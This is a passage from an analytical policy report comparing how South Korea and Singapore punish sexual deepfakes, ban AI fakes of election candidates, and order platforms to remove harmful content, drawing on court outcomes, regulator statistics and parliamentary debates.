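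Many of these teenagers will never face the penalties in the statute. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 78 of the 411 caught in 2024 were between 10 and 14 and exempt from criminal liability. Older minors can go through the juvenile justice system, and the national sentencing guidelines for digital sex crimes apply only to defendants aged 19 or over. The police announcement came with reports of a 15-year-old who had made 590 sexual deepfakes of female celebrities and distributed them through three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. A strict judge would probably sentence an adult who did the same to years in prison.

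### What the courts have done

Judges have often been lenient. ABC News carried an Associated Press report in autumn 2024 that fewer than a third of 87 defendants in deepfake cases had gone to prison. The figures came from the office of lawmaker Kim Nam-hee, and Baek and Park give the breakdown for June 2020 to June 2024. Judges sent 24 people to prison (28%), suspended the sentences of 34, fined 14, acquitted two and deferred sentencing for two. The breakdown lists no outcome for the other 11, and excluding them raises the prison share to about 32%. Judges tended to be more lenient with first-time offenders and those who expressed remorse.

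Han's study of 124 judgments had similar results. Of 129 defendants, 22% went to prison and 48.8% received suspended sentences. A newer study by Jo Hye-min, which Baek and Park also summarise, examined 152 first-instance judgments and found that 42.8% of offenders went to prison, 47.2% received suspended sentences and 6.9% were fined. The share of suspended sentences is nearly the same in the two studies. The difference in prison rates may come from the samples rather than from tougher judges, because the researchers chose their cases in different ways and Jo's included some convictions under other laws.

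Prison sentences vary widely. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced the main defendant to ten years and his co-defendant to four in a case with at least 61 known victims, many of them graduates of Seoul National University. The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years* quotes the victims' lawyer, who found it unusual for a court to impose the full sentence prosecutors requested. The men committed their crimes between July 2020 and April 2024, before the amendments, so judges could already impose long terms in the worst cases.

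A man who ran a Telegram room after the amendments received a much lighter sentence. Over about four months from December 2024, he made sexual deepfakes some 330 times, using the faces of celebrities and people he knew. Helena-son (2026), in *Man who created deepfakes of aespa and LE SSERAFIM receives suspended sentence*, reports that a court in Uijeongbu gave him 18 months, suspended for three years. He will avoid prison if he keeps to the terms of his probation.

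Another court sentenced someone to two and a half years in prison for making and selling sexual deepfakes of two members of the girl group aespa, according to the OECD's *Deepfake Creator Jailed for AI-Generated Sexual Content Targeting K-pop Group aespa*. The offender must also complete a treatment programme and is barred from working with young people for seven years. The prison term is below the three-year minimum for sharing deepfakes online for profit. The sales may have predated that minimum, or the judge may have found mitigating circumstances, which allow Korean courts to go below a statutory minimum. For example, making child sexual exploitation material carries at least five years, but the sentencing guidelines' range for mitigated cases starts at two and a half.

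Civil courts have begun to treat making a fake as an injury in itself. Korean Law Demystified!'s *The Fear of Being Exposed Is Harm Enough* describes a man who used an AI bot on Telegram to make eight videos with one woman's face and saved them on a hard drive. He was sentenced to five years in prison for making sexual fakes. In 2026, two courts ordered him to pay her 12 million won (about $8,600) and another victim 8 million won. The first victim had no evidence that anyone else had seen the videos, but the court accepted that she lived in constant fear of their release. Her award was smaller than the maximum fine for watching such a video.

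### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

If harsher penalties deter people, fewer new deepfakes should appear after October 2024. The longest available data series comes from the KCSC, the content regulator. The Korea Herald published the regulator's latest figures in October 2026.

| Year | Sexual deepfakes sent to the KCSC for review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | |
| 2022 | 3,574 | +87% |
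| 2023 | 7,187 | +101% |
| 2024 | 23,109 | +222% |
| 2025 | 15,808 | −32% |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | Yearly pace of about 26,000, or +65% |

Supporters of the amendments can point out that the annual count fell by almost a third in 2025, the first full year of the new penalties. They can also argue that it was doubling each year before the scandal. If it had kept doubling from its 2023 level, it would have reached about 29,000 in 2025 and 57,000 in 2026, roughly twice the actual number in each year.

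The penalties did not get lighter, so the rise in 2026 is evidence against a lasting deterrent effect. If the pace of the first eight months continues, the year will end about 13% above the 2024 peak. The projection to 57,000 deserves little weight, because few trends double indefinitely.

Still, the series can't settle the question, because it counts the fakes that people found and sent to the regulator, which depends heavily on how hard they were looking. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) gives 812 police reports for the year up to 25 September 2024, of which 367 came after the crackdown began on 28 August. That is fewer than two reports a day before the crackdown and almost 13 a day in its first month. Reports peaked at 17.57 a day in the week of 7 September and had dropped to 2.86 by late October. The number of offenders can hardly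 have risen and fallen that fast. Victims and schools were reporting fakes they would previously have ignored or never found, and some of that surge probably reached the KCSC too. If so, the 2024 figure is inflated, and part of the fall in 2025 was a return to normal.

The regulator's count also rises when it searches more, even if the amount of material stays the same. Human Rights Now reports that the KCSC has about 100 people searching the internet for illegal material without waiting for complaints, and police asked it to delete or block 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds during the 2024–25 crackdown. The KCSC also counts items rather than offenders, so the 15-year-old's 590 videos would make up almost 4% of the 2025 total if all of them had reached the regulator that year.

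New offences distort the police figures more than the KCSC's. A chat room where one person made sexual deepfakes of adults and 40 others watched them might have contained one offender before October 2024, but may now contain 41. Police figures can therefore rise because the law has become broader, even if behaviour has not worsened. This may help explain why police cases increased in 2025 while the KCSC count fell.

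The tools keep getting easier to use. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team at the Seoul police, told the August 2026 forum that offenders need only a few prompts to generate a video to their specifications. If the new penalties persuaded a third of makers to stop, but better apps doubled the output of the rest, the number of fakes would still rise by a third. The penalties would seem to have failed even though they had deterred many people. Article 14-2 does not slow the software's improvement, so police have to keep up with whatever it makes possible.

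Deterrence also depends on whether people expect to be caught, and until recently offenders had good reason not to. Baek and Park report that police suspended 38.2% of their investigations under Article 14-2 in 2023, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes overall. Some victims did not report the crime because they assumed that nobody would find the culprit. A solution rate of 80% might change behaviour more than adding two years to the maximum sentence, but offenders will take time to notice it, and the rate covers only cases that police know about.

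Jung Da-hyun (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that Busan police identified a Seoul traffic officer after months undercover in a Telegram room. Prosecutors had suspended an indictment against him for a similar offence before he joined the force. Police allege that he made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026, which would mean that he continued for almost two years after the amendments. As a police officer, he almost certainly knew the law. One case proves little about deterrence in general, but this one suggests that lenient treatment of a first offence can fail. It also illustrates the value of the undercover powers, since the initial warrant cited only three images and investigators later found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession.

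### Education or punishment

Speakers at the August 2026 forum argued for more education because so many offenders are minors. Cho said many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and had not realised they were committing a serious offence. If that is right, longer sentences can't deter them, because they don't think those sentences apply to them. A longer sentence may also do lasting damage to a 15-year-old who could have learned to behave better.

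Police can't realistically enforce the ban on watching sexual deepfakes against every young viewer, but schools can at least reach all of them. In November 2024 the Education Ministry surveyed 2,145 middle and high school students, and 4.7%, or about one in 20, said they had seen a sexual deepfake. Some of them had come across it by accident or been shown it by a friend, so they may have committed no crime.

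Activists reply that leniency helped create the problem. ReSET, a group that monitors online sexual abuse, told the Associated Press that more boys consume deepfake pornography for fun because the authorities ignored women who demanded tougher punishment. The Education Ministry's survey gives this view some support. When asked why deepfake incidents happen at schools, 54.8% of students chose "as a joke", but 44.1% said offenders expect not to be caught and 38.2% said the punishment is weak. The students were guessing at other people's motives, so their answers are weak evidence of what offenders think.

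The survey also suggests that most teenagers know the rules, since 89.4% said that making these fakes is a crime that deserves punishment. Offenders may be concentrated among the remaining tenth, or suspects may find it useful to tell the police that they didn't know. Either way, another lesson explaining that deepfakes are illegal would tell most students what they already know. School lessons also wouldn't reach the 38% of deepfake suspects who are adults.

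Baek and Park favour education but want to change its content. Korean lessons have mostly taught students how to recognise digital sex crimes and avoid becoming a victim or an offender. Baek and Park would treat students as bystanders and focus on what happens to a victim after the first offence, such as rumours, blame, and acquaintances who keep sending her the video to ask if she is in it. Students would learn to report a fake to the police or the KCSC, or to ask a support centre for advice, rather than forward it or confront her with it. This seems more promising than repeating the law, since a fake in a class chat relies on classmates to watch and share it, and most of them already disapprove, but it is unclear whether such lessons would change what students do.

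When the ministry asked students what would prevent deepfake crimes, 85.5% chose education and 79.8% chose fast and certain punishment. The two are compatible, particularly if the punishment for minors is quick and modest. The same survey found that 2.8% of students had been victims of a sexual deepfake. If the ministry repeated that question every year, it would have a measure of abuse that does not depend on how many people the KCSC employs or how many offences the Assembly has added.

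## Bans on fake candidate videos during elections

A fake of a candidate does most of its damage shortly before a vote, while a sexual deepfake hurts its victim whenever it appears. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread of Michal Šimečka, a pro-European candidate, discussing electoral fraud with a journalist. He had led in the polls but lost. In the speech *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill* (2024), He Ting Ru, an opposition member of Singapore's Parliament, said political scientists had mostly concluded that the clip alone did not cause his defeat.

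Singapore and South Korea both ban fake videos of candidates for a limited time before each election. Singapore's ban lasted 18 days in 2025, while South Korea's lasts 90.

### How Singapore's ban works

The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024, or ELIONA, applies from the day the President issues the writ of election, which formally calls the vote, until polls close. Some members of Parliament wanted a longer ban. The minister in charge, Josephine Teo, replied that nobody knows the polling date until the writ is issued, so the ban can't be set to start a fixed number of days before it (Teo, in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*).

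Between the issue of the election writ and nomination day, the ban protects only people who have paid the election deposit and agreed to let the Elections Department publish their names. Someone who wants to keep a candidacy secret can pay the deposit and withhold consent, but the ban won't protect them until they are nominated. After nomination day, it covers all nominated candidates.

During this period it is an offence to publish, share, repost or pay to boost a realistic fake of a candidate. Even a small edit can count. The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) gives the examples of adding a long pause between two sentences that the candidate really spoke, and changing the setting of a genuine speech about public housing from a vacant plot to a temple. Labelling the fake is no defence, because viewers may miss the label and other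 users can remove it. People who share a fake have a defence if they can prove that they did not know it was false and had no reason to believe it was.

A candidate who finds such a fake can file an online request with the Returning Officer, the official who runs the election, and declare that the depiction is false. Rival candidates and members of the public can also report a fake, which helps when the fake flatters the person shown. Officials will still normally ask the person shown for a declaration. According to *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* (2024), the Returning Officer would act without a declaration only in exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known.

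The Returning Officer's team also checks the file with detection software. One tool, AlchemiX, compares a suspected deepfake with a recording of the speaker's real voice. The software can help show whether someone manipulated the file, but officials rely mainly on the candidate's account of what happened.

If the complaint is valid, the Returning Officer can order the person who posted the fake, a social media service or an internet access provider to remove it or block it in Singapore. The officer can also order that an account's activity be stopped or reduced. Teo expects recipients to comply within hours. Anyone who thinks an order is wrong can send evidence to the Returning Officer and, if that fails, ask a court to review the decision.

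| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Publishing a banned fake | S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Ignoring an order, for a social media service | S$1 million |
| Ignoring an order, for anyone else | S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Knowingly making a false declaration, for a candidate | S$2,000, disqualification from standing and loss of the seat if elected |

He Ting Ru, whose Workers' Party supported the bill, asked whether a S$1 million penalty would make companies worth a trillion dollars comply. Teo answered that the amount matches penalties in Singapore's other online laws and that being penalised would also damage a platform's reputation.

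The ban has two main exceptions. One covers private or domestic communication. Whether it applies depends on how many people in Singapore can see the content, whether the group is closed and how its members know each other. A family chat is exempt, but a ministry spokesperson told Mothership that a 500-person WhatsApp group on current affairs is not, because "random people" can join it. The other exception lets authorised news agencies show a fake when they report on it. He Ting Ru objected that many readers skim headlines and pictures, so a report about a fake could help spread it. Teo compared such reports to news stories that reproduce scam messages to warn people about them.

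### The first use, in April and May 2025

The ban first applied from 15 April 2025, when the writ of election was issued, until polls closed on 3 May (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*, 2025). The Elections Department announced the new rules on 15 April (Chelvan and Chan, *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*, 2025).

At about the same time, a fake video showed Halimah Yacob, a former president, criticising the government. Marketing-Interactive (2025) reports that she denied making it and noted that it included her voice. She filed a police report, but the new ban did not apply because she was not a candidate. Members of Parliament had raised this problem during the debate, using the example of a fake celebrity endorsement. Teo had replied that covering non-candidates would require a test of who is influential enough to protect, and that who qualified could change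 during a campaign.

It is unclear whether the Returning Officer issued any orders under the deepfake ban in those 18 days. A count of all blocked election posts could overstate the number of deepfakes, because ELIONA also extended the blocking power to two older rules. One requires election advertising to carry publication details, and the other prohibits foreigners from publishing it. The Returning Officer can therefore order a platform to block a foreign politician's post even if its content is genuine.

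There were probably few orders, if any. The government had promised to notify the public of orders against offending content, so a large number would have been hard to miss. Marketing-Interactive reported that, after the election, Teo said most of the AI-generated content had been light-hearted and credited the public's vigilance.

A low number of fakes could mean that the ban deterred people. This is plausible for candidates and party workers, who live in Singapore and would be easy to punish, but less plausible for anonymous accounts and hardly plausible for people abroad. If deterrence were the main reason, some fakes might also have targeted people the ban does not protect instead of candidates. The Halimah video fits that pattern, but it is only one video and may have appeared before the ban began.

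Alternatively, there may have been little to deter, because the same party has always won and a forger would have little hope of changing who governs, although individual seats can be close. Connected to India's *Singapore General Elections* reports that AI videos about the election appeared on TikTok from the day the writ was issued. If most were as harmless as Teo said, the law had little to do with the calm.

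The authorities may also have missed fakes. They had teams monitoring the internet, but closed chats are exempt from the ban and hard to observe. The system depends on candidates to notice and report fakes. A candidate who sees a clumsy fake may post a denial rather than draw more attention to it by filing a formal declaration.

The most likely of these explanations seems to be that there was little threat, though much of the evidence for this comes from the minister who introduced the law. Researchers could test it at the next election by using the same method to search public posts for fakes of candidates and prominent non-candidates before, during and after the ban. If fakes became rarer only for candidates and only during the ban, that would be good evidence that the ban deterred people from posting them.

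### South Korea's 90-day ban

During the 2022 presidential race, the conservative candidate Yoon Suk Yeol promoted himself with an avatar called "AI Yoon", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. Lawmakers later disagreed about how much of this technology to allow. They compromised on a complete ban close to elections and mandatory labels at other times, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2023, and it took effect on 29 January 2024.

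Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act prohibits anyone from making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-generated sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for campaigning, from 90 days before an election until election day. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. The maximum fine is almost 50 times the fine for an individual in Singapore.

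Unlike Singapore's law, Article 82-8 does not require the content to be false. It would cover a realistic AI video that accurately illustrates a candidate's housing policy, even if the video were labelled and the candidate had approved it. In its casebook for the June 2026 elections, the National Election Commission says it asks whether someone could mistake the material for reality without studying it closely or knowing the background. Campaigners must delete older deepfakes from the internet before the 90 days begin. Singapore's ban covers reposting an old fake, but the bill has no similar duty to delete earlier posts.

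| | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Length | From the writ to the close of polls | 90 days |
| Content | Realistic false depictions of candidates | Realistic AI media used for campaigning, true or false |
| Edits made without AI | Covered | Not covered |
| AI newsreader who praises a candidate | Not covered unless a candidate is misrepresented | Covered if realistic |
| Labelled fakes | Banned | Banned during the 90 days, allowed earlier |

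The Korean ban is narrower in one respect, since the casebook excludes pictures altered by hand in Photoshop or Paint. An image made with Photoshop's AI features may be illegal, however, so two edits that look the same to a voter could have different legal consequences. Singapore avoids this problem by covering any digital method.

The Korean ban also depends on whether the material counts as campaigning. Legislators may use deepfakes to report on their own work in the Assembly, provided the report is not disguised campaigning. If a supporter makes a similar video about a legislator's achievements, the commission treats it as campaigning.

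Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban in October 2025. The group argues in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) that the law punishes people for choosing a particular tool. Its examples include satire, reconstructions of real events that nobody filmed, and voters who use an invented persona to avoid retaliation. It also notes that election law already punished false statements about candidates before 2023, and that the commission had said this offence could cover deepfakes.

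The group is right that the ban covers much more than deception. A law that required labels and banned only false depictions would restrict much less political speech. The ban's defenders could reply that a ban on all realistic AI campaigning is easier to apply quickly, because officials don't have to find out whether a candidate really said something. The narrower law would need something like Singapore's candidate declaration to be enforced quickly.

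### Thousands of removals, few prosecutions

| Election | National Election Commission figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, parliamentary | 388 | Deepfakes taken down, as of October 2024 |
| June 2025, presidential | 10,510 | Deletion requests |
| June 2026, local | 10,319 by 27 May | Deletion requests, with a week still to go |

Teo cited the first figure to Singapore's Parliament, and the other two come from The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The increase between 2024 and 2025 is about 27-fold, though completed removals and requests are slightly different measures. Much of the increase is probably due to tools becoming easier to use. In April 2025, when many people were turning their profile pictures into Studio Ghibli-style cartoons, the commission warned voters that they could break the law with AI images even of a candidate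 they supported.

The commission was also searching harder. It set up special response teams on 9 April 2025, and the government had a new detection model for the 2026 elections, according to *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026). The totals don't measure how many people saw the posts. They also don't separate deceptive posts from the rest, because the ban is so broad that a flattering portrait and a fabricated confession each count as one post.

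Criminal cases have been much rarer. The commission filed its first criminal complaint under the ban in May 2025, against three people, according to the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the allegations included 35 posts of images showing candidates in prison uniforms and ten YouTube videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Around the time of the presidential election, nobody had yet been indicted under the ban, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*.

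Reports of "first" cases since then can be misleading. In December 2025 a local election commission fined two people 5 million won each, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes as the first enforcement case. They had probably broken the labelling rule rather than the 90-day ban, because the ban for the June 2026 elections did not begin until 5 March and the minimum fine for breaking it is 10 million won. In February 2026, also before the ban began, the authorities reported a candidate to police over a false video, according to the OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026).

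The more serious allegations involve organised campaigns. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) reports that police investigated claims that a candidate's campaign in the 2026 race for governor of South Gyeongsang Province had produced deepfakes to defame an opponent, and that they suspected public officials were involved. Such a case may justify a criminal investigation even long after the videos are gone, because a campaign that cheats could benefit from the result for years.

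Police took action against 4,191 people over the June 2026 elections, but that total covers every kind of election offence, from assault to smears. The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 as the deadline for cases from those elections. It is unclear how many prosecutions under Article 82-8 began before then.

Violating the Korean ban can bring seven years in prison, but the commission mostly uses the ban to get posts deleted. That may be sensible, since quick deletion can protect the vote in a way a trial can't. But the heavy penalties may still deter lawful satire, and there is little sign that they have discouraged the people who post thousands of illegal items.

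### Officials judging truth during a campaign

He Ting Ru repeated a 2020 paper's warning that panics about technology encourage quick fixes that "centralise control over truth". In Singapore, part of the concern is that people who work for the government can remove material its opponents have posted during a campaign, since the Returning Officer is a public official and the Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office.

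Teo replied that the law treats all candidates alike and that officials don't consider whether a fake helps or hurts the person it shows. The ban is also short, and it lets the Returning Officer decide only whether a candidate really said or did what a piece of media shows, not whether a party's claims about housing or immigration are true. Singapore's general falsehoods law already gives wider powers to ministers outside election periods and to appointed alternates during them, so ELIONA adds fairly little to what the authorities can suppress.

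This reply is convincing for public events. If a video shows a candidate insulting voters at a rally, hundreds of people can say whether it happened. A private conversation is much harder to verify. Suppose the Slovak recording had been real and had surfaced in Singapore two days before polling. The candidate could declare it fake. Detection software might give no clear answer, and He Ting Ru pointed out that even experts now disagree about whether some recordings are genuine. The Returning Officer would then have to rely heavily on the word of the candidate, who has the most to gain from the recording's removal.

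The penalty for a false declaration is meant to stop candidates from claiming that a real recording is fake. Losing a seat is a serious threat to a candidate who expects to win, but it matters less to one who will probably lose if the recording stays up. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the candidate knowingly lied about a conversation that perhaps two people heard.

Because the ban is short, such a mistake is harder to correct. The person who posted the recording could appeal, but the vote might be over before a court ruled. Authorised news agencies could still report on the recording under the exception that He Ting Ru criticised, but this safeguard is weak if they accept the candidate's denial. For private recordings, the Returning Officer could instead ask platforms to attach a notice that the candidate denies the recording is real. That would stop fewer fakes but do less harm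 if the candidate was lying.

Officials enforcing South Korea's ban mostly don't have to decide whether content is true, but they still have to make difficult judgements. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* describes a picture posted on 13 May 2026 of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, who was running for office. The man is seen from behind, carrying shopping through a market in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket. Officials have to decide whether such a picture looks real and whether it amounts to campaigning. If the commission's 2026 count of deletion requests began with the ban on 5 March, the average was about 120 a day, which leaves little time for close cases.

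Voters also need to trust whoever makes these decisions. Ballot shortages disrupted voting at dozens of polling stations in June 2026, and the commission came under criminal investigation (Jung Min-ho, 2026, *Election commission faces probe, major overhaul*). In October a special counsel said officials had entered false turnout figures at 30 election commissions across the country (Yoon, 2026, *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions*). Neither scandal was about deepfakes, but both give people whose posts the commission deleted a reason to doubt its judgement.

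## Orders to platforms to remove content

A deepfake can stay online even after its maker is sent to prison. Four Singaporean laws let authorities order people and companies to correct, remove or block content at any time, not only during elections. South Korea's regulator also tries to get harmful content removed, but it has little power over foreign websites.

### Four laws with different triggers

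| Law | Trigger | Who gives the order | Who can receive it | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), 2019 | A false statement of fact, if action is in the public interest | Any minister | The person who posted it, platforms, internet access providers | Up to S$20,000 and 12 months in prison for an individual, S$1 million for a platform |
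| Broadcasting Act amendments, 2022 | The most serious content, such as child sexual exploitation or terrorism | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Social media platforms, internet access providers | Up to S$1 million for a platform, S$500,000 for an access provider |
| Online Criminal Harms Act, 2023 | Suspected link to a listed offence | The government, including the police | Any online service, organisation or individual | Fines or prison, and up to S$1 million for breaking the social media code |
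| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, 2025 | A report of one of 13 online harms | Commissioner of Online Safety | The person who posted it, group administrators, platforms | Disobeying is a crime, and the commissioner can have the service blocked |

Under POFMA, a minister can act against a false or misleading statement of fact communicated in Singapore if the minister considers it in the public interest to do so. The public interest includes protecting security, public health and elections, and preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. Ministers most often use a correction direction, which requires the person who posted the statement to add a notice that it is false, with a link to the government's version of the facts, but lets them leave the original up. Ministers can also order a person to take a post down, or order a platform to show the correction or block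 the post.

The 2022 amendments cover a much smaller range of content. Koh lists child sexual exploitation, terrorism, posts advocating suicide or self-harm, and material that incites racial or religious tension. Since 2023, a related code has required Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X, TikTok and the local forum HardwareZone to look for child sexual abuse and terrorist material themselves and to report to IMDA every year.

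Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act came into force in two stages, in February and June 2024 (Singapore Statutes Online, *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023*, 2023). It covers offences such as scams, drug dealing, illegal gambling and threats to racial harmony. For scams and malicious cyber activity, the government can act as soon as it suspects that someone is preparing the offence. This is useful against deepfakes, since a fake video of a minister recommending an investment may circulate for days before anyone loses money.

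### The August 2026 codes

Singapore's police issued new codes of practice under the Online Criminal Harms Act on 17 August 2026 (Singapore Police Force, *Issuance Of Codes Of Practice Under The Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026). A code requires a platform to change how its service works for everyone, whereas a direction deals with particular content or accounts.

The messaging code applies to WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet. These services must prevent fake accounts from impersonating government officials, according to AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). They must also ask users for consent before an unknown contact adds them to a group, warn them about suspicious accounts and let them filter messages and calls from strangers.

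Under a new Singapore code, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify their advertisers' identities and block financial advertisements from unlicensed providers, or face fines of up to S$1 million (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code*). An enhanced code for shopping sites adds login and advertising safeguards. Platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply, and proposed legislation could raise the maximum penalty to S$10 million.

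The advertiser check is a promising defence against deepfake scams because nobody has to work out whether a video is fake. If an unlicensed company pays for an ad in which a deepfake of a celebrity recommends shares, the platform has to reject the advertisement even if the deepfake is undetectable. The check doesn't cover deepfakes that users share for free.

Police figures suggest that the earlier codes, from 2024, may have helped. Scam cases reported on the designated services fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* (2026). But the figure covers all scams, most of which may not involve deepfakes, and some scammers may have moved to services the codes did not cover. A comparison with those services would show how much of the fall the codes caused.

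### What happens to a victim's report

Renae Cheng, a content creator, has spent two years dealing with AI-generated videos on TikTok in which a stranger kisses and gropes her. AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) reports that the harasser who made them lives overseas and also sent her rape and death threats. TikTok told her the videos did not break its rules. In July 2026 they were still online, and she planned to go to the Online Safety Commission (OSC), which had opened the week before.

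Cheng would first have to choose a category of harm. Singapore Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), as introduced in Parliament, defines an intimate image as one that shows a person's genital or anal region, a woman's breasts, or a private act. Private acts include sexual acts that people do not ordinarily do in public. A kiss probably doesn't qualify, and groping is arguable. The online harassment category fits her case better because it covers sexual or abusive material that is likely to cause distress.

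The category affects how soon she can file. Victims of intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harass them) can go straight to the OSC. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report to the platform and wait 24 hours. Cheng has already complained to TikTok several times, so the waiting period should not delay her much. She must also be a Singapore citizen or permanent resident, or have another connection to the country that regulations recognise.

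The OSC can then act quickly. Under the bill, the commissioner needs only a "reason to suspect" that harm has occurred, and the victim's report can be enough to supply it. The commissioner does not have to hear from the person who posted the material first. In Cheng's case, the commissioner could:

- order the harasser to remove the videos and not post similar ones
- order TikTok to block the videos for users in Singapore
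- order TikTok to stop the harasser's account from interacting with users in Singapore

The bill gives the commissioner stronger powers over platforms designated in regulations, which are likely to be the large ones. The commissioner can also order these platforms to block identical copies and to restrict new accounts that the harasser opens over the next two years. An order can cover every post that contains a particular phrase or tags a particular username, including future posts. This saves the victim from reporting each new link, but it can also block innocent posts. The bill explicitly permits such orders despite that risk.

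These orders would mostly help Cheng inside Singapore. Relatives abroad could still watch the videos unless TikTok chose to remove them everywhere. The commissioner also couldn't order TikTok to disable the harasser's account altogether, because that power covers only accounts owned by Singaporean citizens, permanent residents or organisations, or by people physically in Singapore.

Anyone who receives an order can ask the commissioner to reconsider and then go to an appeal committee, but must comply in the meantime. If a platform refuses, the commissioner can order internet access providers to block it and app stores to stop offering its app. This threat is credible against a small pornographic website but less so against TikTok, since blocking it over a few videos would affect everyone in Singapore who uses it.

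Cheng could also sue. The OSC can require a platform to hand over a user's name or contact details and pass them to the victim for uses such as a court claim, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026). But the platform may have only a throwaway email address, and a Singapore judgment against someone overseas may be hard to enforce. TikTok would be easier to sue. Once a victim notifies a platform of a harm, it must take reasonable steps, and if it doesn't, courts can award damages or order it to stop the harm.

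People who run chat groups can be liable too. In one of the bill's examples, a group's administrator invites users to share intimate images of women. The administrator requires users to confirm that the women consented, but knows from the kind of users and images in the group that some of them probably did not. A victim could sue the administrator without finding out who posted her picture. This kind of liability would suit the Telegram rooms at the centre of South Korea's deepfake scandal, if someone could identify the administrators.

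Platforms may still remove too much. The bill protects them from liability when they obey an order in good faith and with reasonable care, and it makes disobeying a crime, so they have little reason to defend a user whose post was lawful. It also lets them sue anyone who sends them a frivolous or knowingly false notice, but few are likely to do so.

The process is also hard on victims because they must fill in separate forms to get content removed, seek compensation, identify an anonymous user and ask the police to investigate. Each platform has its own reporting form too. A woman threatened with AI-generated sexual images of herself asked why she couldn't tell her story once and tick boxes for where to send it.

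### The deepfake category is still closed

The 2025 Act has a specific category for deepfakes, "inauthentic material abuse", but the OSC did not open it at launch. On 15 October 2026, *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026) still directed victims to the OSC only for the five harms it has covered since launch.

Many deepfake victims can already get help. The bill's definition of an intimate image includes images altered or generated "by any means", and it gives a realistic AI recording of a person in a sexual act as an example. The victim of a nudifying app can therefore report the picture as intimate image abuse.

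The missing category matters most for fakes that are neither sexual nor abusive. It covers realistic audio or video that misrepresents what someone said or did and is likely to cause them distress. The victim doesn't have to appear in it. In one example, someone digitally adds another person's number plate to a photograph of a car hitting a pedestrian. Unless the post also amounts to harassment or doxxing, the plate's owner may have to wait until the new category takes effect.

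Under the 2025 bill, a video with a prominent "AI-generated" label falls outside this category, because a reasonable person would no longer believe it. This leaves more room for parody than the election ban, under which a labelled fake of a candidate is still illegal. However, a user can crop out the label and repost the video, and the victim would then have to report the new copy.

A label might also weaken a complaint about intimate images, since the definition excludes an image that no reasonable person would believe depicts the victim. A man who posts a realistic nude of a colleague labelled "made with AI" could argue that nobody would believe it was her. The colleague could still report it as harassment, which doesn't depend on realism, but she would first have to report it to the platform and wait a day. South Korea's criminal offence avoids this problem because it has no realism requirement.

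### The OSC's first months

The OSC received around 200 reports in its first month (Koh, 2026, *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases*). By the end of its second month, it had received more than 500, and platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports it referred to them (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). Doxxing and harassment were the most common complaints.

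The 90% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. It covers only the reports that the OSC referred to platforms, not all 500. A report might also count as resolved if the platform removed the post, the user deleted it, or the platform explained why it should stay up. The figure doesn't show how long resolution took, which matters because users can save and repost an image within minutes.

Speed was one of the main reasons for creating the OSC. Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill* cites a 2025 IMDA study that found platforms took about five days or more to act on valid reports. The OSC has promised to handle reports as quickly as possible but has set no deadline. If it published the median time from report to removal, anyone could compare that figure with the platforms' five days or more.

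The cases ministers have described suggest that the OSC often doesn't need its formal powers. When someone posted two children's phone numbers and photographs, the OSC worked with the platform to remove the posts and suspend the accounts. In another case, it issued a formal direction to a pornographic website that was hosting a woman's intimate recording, and the website took the video down. It is unclear where that website was based or how often other websites would comply.

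### AI newsreaders with no victim

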